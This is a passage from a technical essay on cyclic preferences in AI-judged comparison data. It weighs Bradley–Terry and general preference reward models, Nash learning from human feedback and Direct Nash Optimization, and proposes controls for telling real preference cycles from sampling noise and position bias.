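The hybrids beat the better of the other two models by 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points. On the Ties subset, the larger hybrid's lead of 0.98 points amounts to one prompt out of 102. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components from the hybrids, accuracy changed by up to 1.14 points, and for one Llama version it rose by 0.58. Differences of about a point may therefore reflect design details rather than the ability to represent cycles. RewardBench 2 also tests whether a model prefers good answers to bad ones, which a model can do by giving each answer a single score.

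The size of the cyclic part doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences are. Mathematically separating it from the ordinary ranking requires the answers' vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the ordinary ranking.

They also used the hybrid to train a language model over three rounds. The trained model won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% when trained with a Bradley–Terry reward. But in round t, the training schedule weights the ordinary reward by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and a weight of 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the ordinary reward. We can't attribute the gain to cycles without a control that uses the same schedule but no cyclic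 part.

Umer and colleagues report a much larger gain from reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples answers from a language model and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3 8B and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. The table compares three training methods, using reward models with 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Bradley–Terry reward | General preference model |
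|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimisation | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| General preference optimisation | 40.37% | 38.98% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 41.92% | 56.51% |

The general preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry under both older methods, so representing cycles wasn't enough to produce the gain. The version that reached 56.51% also rescales the score from each circle separately and reduces the weight of any circle that starts to dominate. This is meant to stop the language model from exploiting a single feature such as length.

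This method gives each answer one number, based on its average score against the other seven answers sampled for the same prompt. In a symmetric cycle, if a group contains A, B and C equally often, every average is zero and the scores don't favour any answer. If A is more common, C has the highest average because it beats A, so training shifts towards C. Because the method rewards whatever beats the model's current answers, the answer it favours in a cycle keeps changing as the model changes.

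### Training toward a policy that nothing beats

In Nash learning from human feedback, a developer looks for a policy, meaning a probability of giving each answer, that no other policy beats on average. This doesn't require a fixed ranking of answers. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the developer first trains a preference model to predict P(A,B) from the two answers together, then searches for the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies in which the one that produces the preferred answer wins.

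In the 60% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time. Suppose another policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. To avoid losing on average to a rival that always answers A, it must give C, which beats A, at least as often as B, which loses to A, so c ≥ b. The same reasoning gives a ≥ c against B and b ≥ a against C. All three hold only if a = b = c = 1/3. This policy wins (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 50% of the time against any single answer, and therefore against any mixture.

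Near-duplicates don't distort this solution. Two identical versions of A split A's third between them, whereas adding the duplicate changed the Bradley–Terry ranking. A cycle among inferior answers has no effect either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the equilibrium always gives a single answer if one beats all the others, and otherwise mixes several.

When the margins differ, the equilibrium can favor a different response from the one Bradley–Terry ranks first. Suppose A beats B in 90% of runs, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. The equilibrium assigns C a probability of two-thirds, and A and B one-sixth each. Bradley–Terry would put A first, because A's average win rate is 65% and C's is 50%. If A actually beats C in 60% of runs, then A beats both rivals and the equilibrium should assign it a probability of 1. But with 21 runs on that pair, the majority would wrongly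 favor C about 17% of the time, and that one error could cut A's probability to about one-sixth.

More data can correct such a mistake only if the developer uses it to update the preference model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that Nash methods normally optimise against a fixed preference model, so any false cycle in that model becomes part of the game these methods try to solve.

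In an early test on summarisation, a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained on a reward, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to many opponents and reports further gains over two-player versions. But better results don't show that the preferences were cyclic, because these methods also change how training data are generated and used.

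The most practical versions may not train on cycles. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented one, Direct Nash Optimization. For each prompt, a language model wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6, and pairs whose ratings differed enough went into ordinary DPO training. Since each answer has one rating, the pairs from one set of ratings can't form a cycle.

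This procedure nevertheless raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds. Tsai and colleagues caution that the theory's guarantees don't cover the practical version. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o supplied the example answers, the training ratings and the final verdicts. Removing GPT-4o's answers from the training data lowered the win rate by 6.9 points. Fresh samples and a stronger model's answers can thus improve a language model even when no preferences are cyclic.

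### One reward for several orderings

A reward model can misrepresent a mixture of orderings even when the averaged preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a judge ranks four answers, from best to worst, as A, C, D, B in half its runs, when it gives most weight to accuracy, and as B, C, D, A in the other half, when it gives most weight to brevity. C always beats D, and every other pair splits evenly. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D. C gets the highest score although neither ordering puts it first, and the model predicts that C will beat A 63% of the time when the true rate is 50%.

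C may be a sensible compromise between accuracy and brevity. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda scores, which favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide opinion. But a user who needs an accurate answer would prefer A, and one who needs a short answer would prefer B.

The pairwise rates don't determine which orderings were averaged. A judge that ranks the answers C, D, A, B in half its runs and B, A, C, D in the rest produces the same rates, and this judge does put C first half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method based only on pairwise rates can always recover how often each answer comes first. The rates only set an upper limit, because an answer can't come first more often than its lowest win rate. Here, A, B and C can each come first in at most half the runs, and D can never come first.

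Nash learning doesn't preserve the mixture either. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both Nash learning and reward training produce a policy that always gives A if 51% of runs favour A and 49% favour B. If the split shifts by just over 1 percentage point, the policy always gives B. Kim and colleagues instead infer the possible shares favouring each answer and make the policy roughly proportional to them. That is attractive when the shares represent groups of people, but an AI judge's shares may only reflect its temperature or the wording of its instructions.

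Training separate rewards requires knowing which ordering produced each verdict. Developers could have the judge rank all the answers in one run, which gives several comparisons from the same ordering if the judge applies it throughout. Or they could ask for separate verdicts on accuracy and brevity and store the criterion with each one. A conditional reward model would then take the criterion as an input and could learn to score A high on accuracy and low on brevity. Developers would still need a rule for choosing or weighting the criteria when a user asks a question.

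This is still necessary when two judges' overall rankings agree. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS ranked the moral dilemmas similarly overall, although some of their inferred orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS ranked them differently overall but shared some orderings. Some inferred orderings also contain plain factual mistakes, which separate rewards would preserve.

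### Evidence that would justify the extra complexity

If the apparent cycles in AI-labelled data come from sampling noise, a more flexible reward model will learn the noise. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 sets of three answers among which the judge is completely indifferent. With 21 runs per pair, about 140 sets would show a cycle in which each answer wins at least 60% of its runs against the next. With 100 runs per pair, the expected number is less than one. Most training datasets have only one verdict per pair, so developers can't use them to tell real cycles from chance ones.

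Position bias can also create cycles, as shown earlier, and repeating the comparisons in the same order doesn't remove them. A general preference model doesn't take the order as input, so it would fit such a cycle as if it came from the answers. Few cycles seem to remain after averaging over both orders, and Brocai and Becker's six judges produced no full cycles.

The case for cyclic rewards would be strong if the same cycles reappeared in new runs with reworded instructions and both presentation orders counted equally. The cyclic model should also predict pairs left out of its training better than a single ordering that allows some pairs to be harder to compare. As a control, a developer could train the cyclic model on artificial verdicts generated from the best-fitting single ordering, with the same number of runs and the same position bias. If the model improves just as much on these verdicts,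 cycles do not explain the improvement. Finally, the developer should compare training with and without the cyclic part, using the same optimiser and verdicts over several training runs.

These checks are affordable for an AI judge. Judging three pairs 50 times in each order produces 300 verdicts, which cost less than three dollars by Lambert's estimate. A developer could begin with sets of answers in which none beats all the others, because a cycle would change which answer Nash learning chooses only in those sets.

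Cycles in votes pooled over many people should be treated differently from cycles in an AI judge's verdicts. If a third of users hold each of Condorcet's three rankings, the cycle reflects those users' actual preferences, and asking more of them won't remove it. A developer may then have good reason to give each group's favourite some of the time. The developer has no comparable reason to represent each of an AI judge's runs. If the judge's cycle comes from switching criteria between pairs, the developer can decide which criteria matter and instruct the judge to apply them every time.
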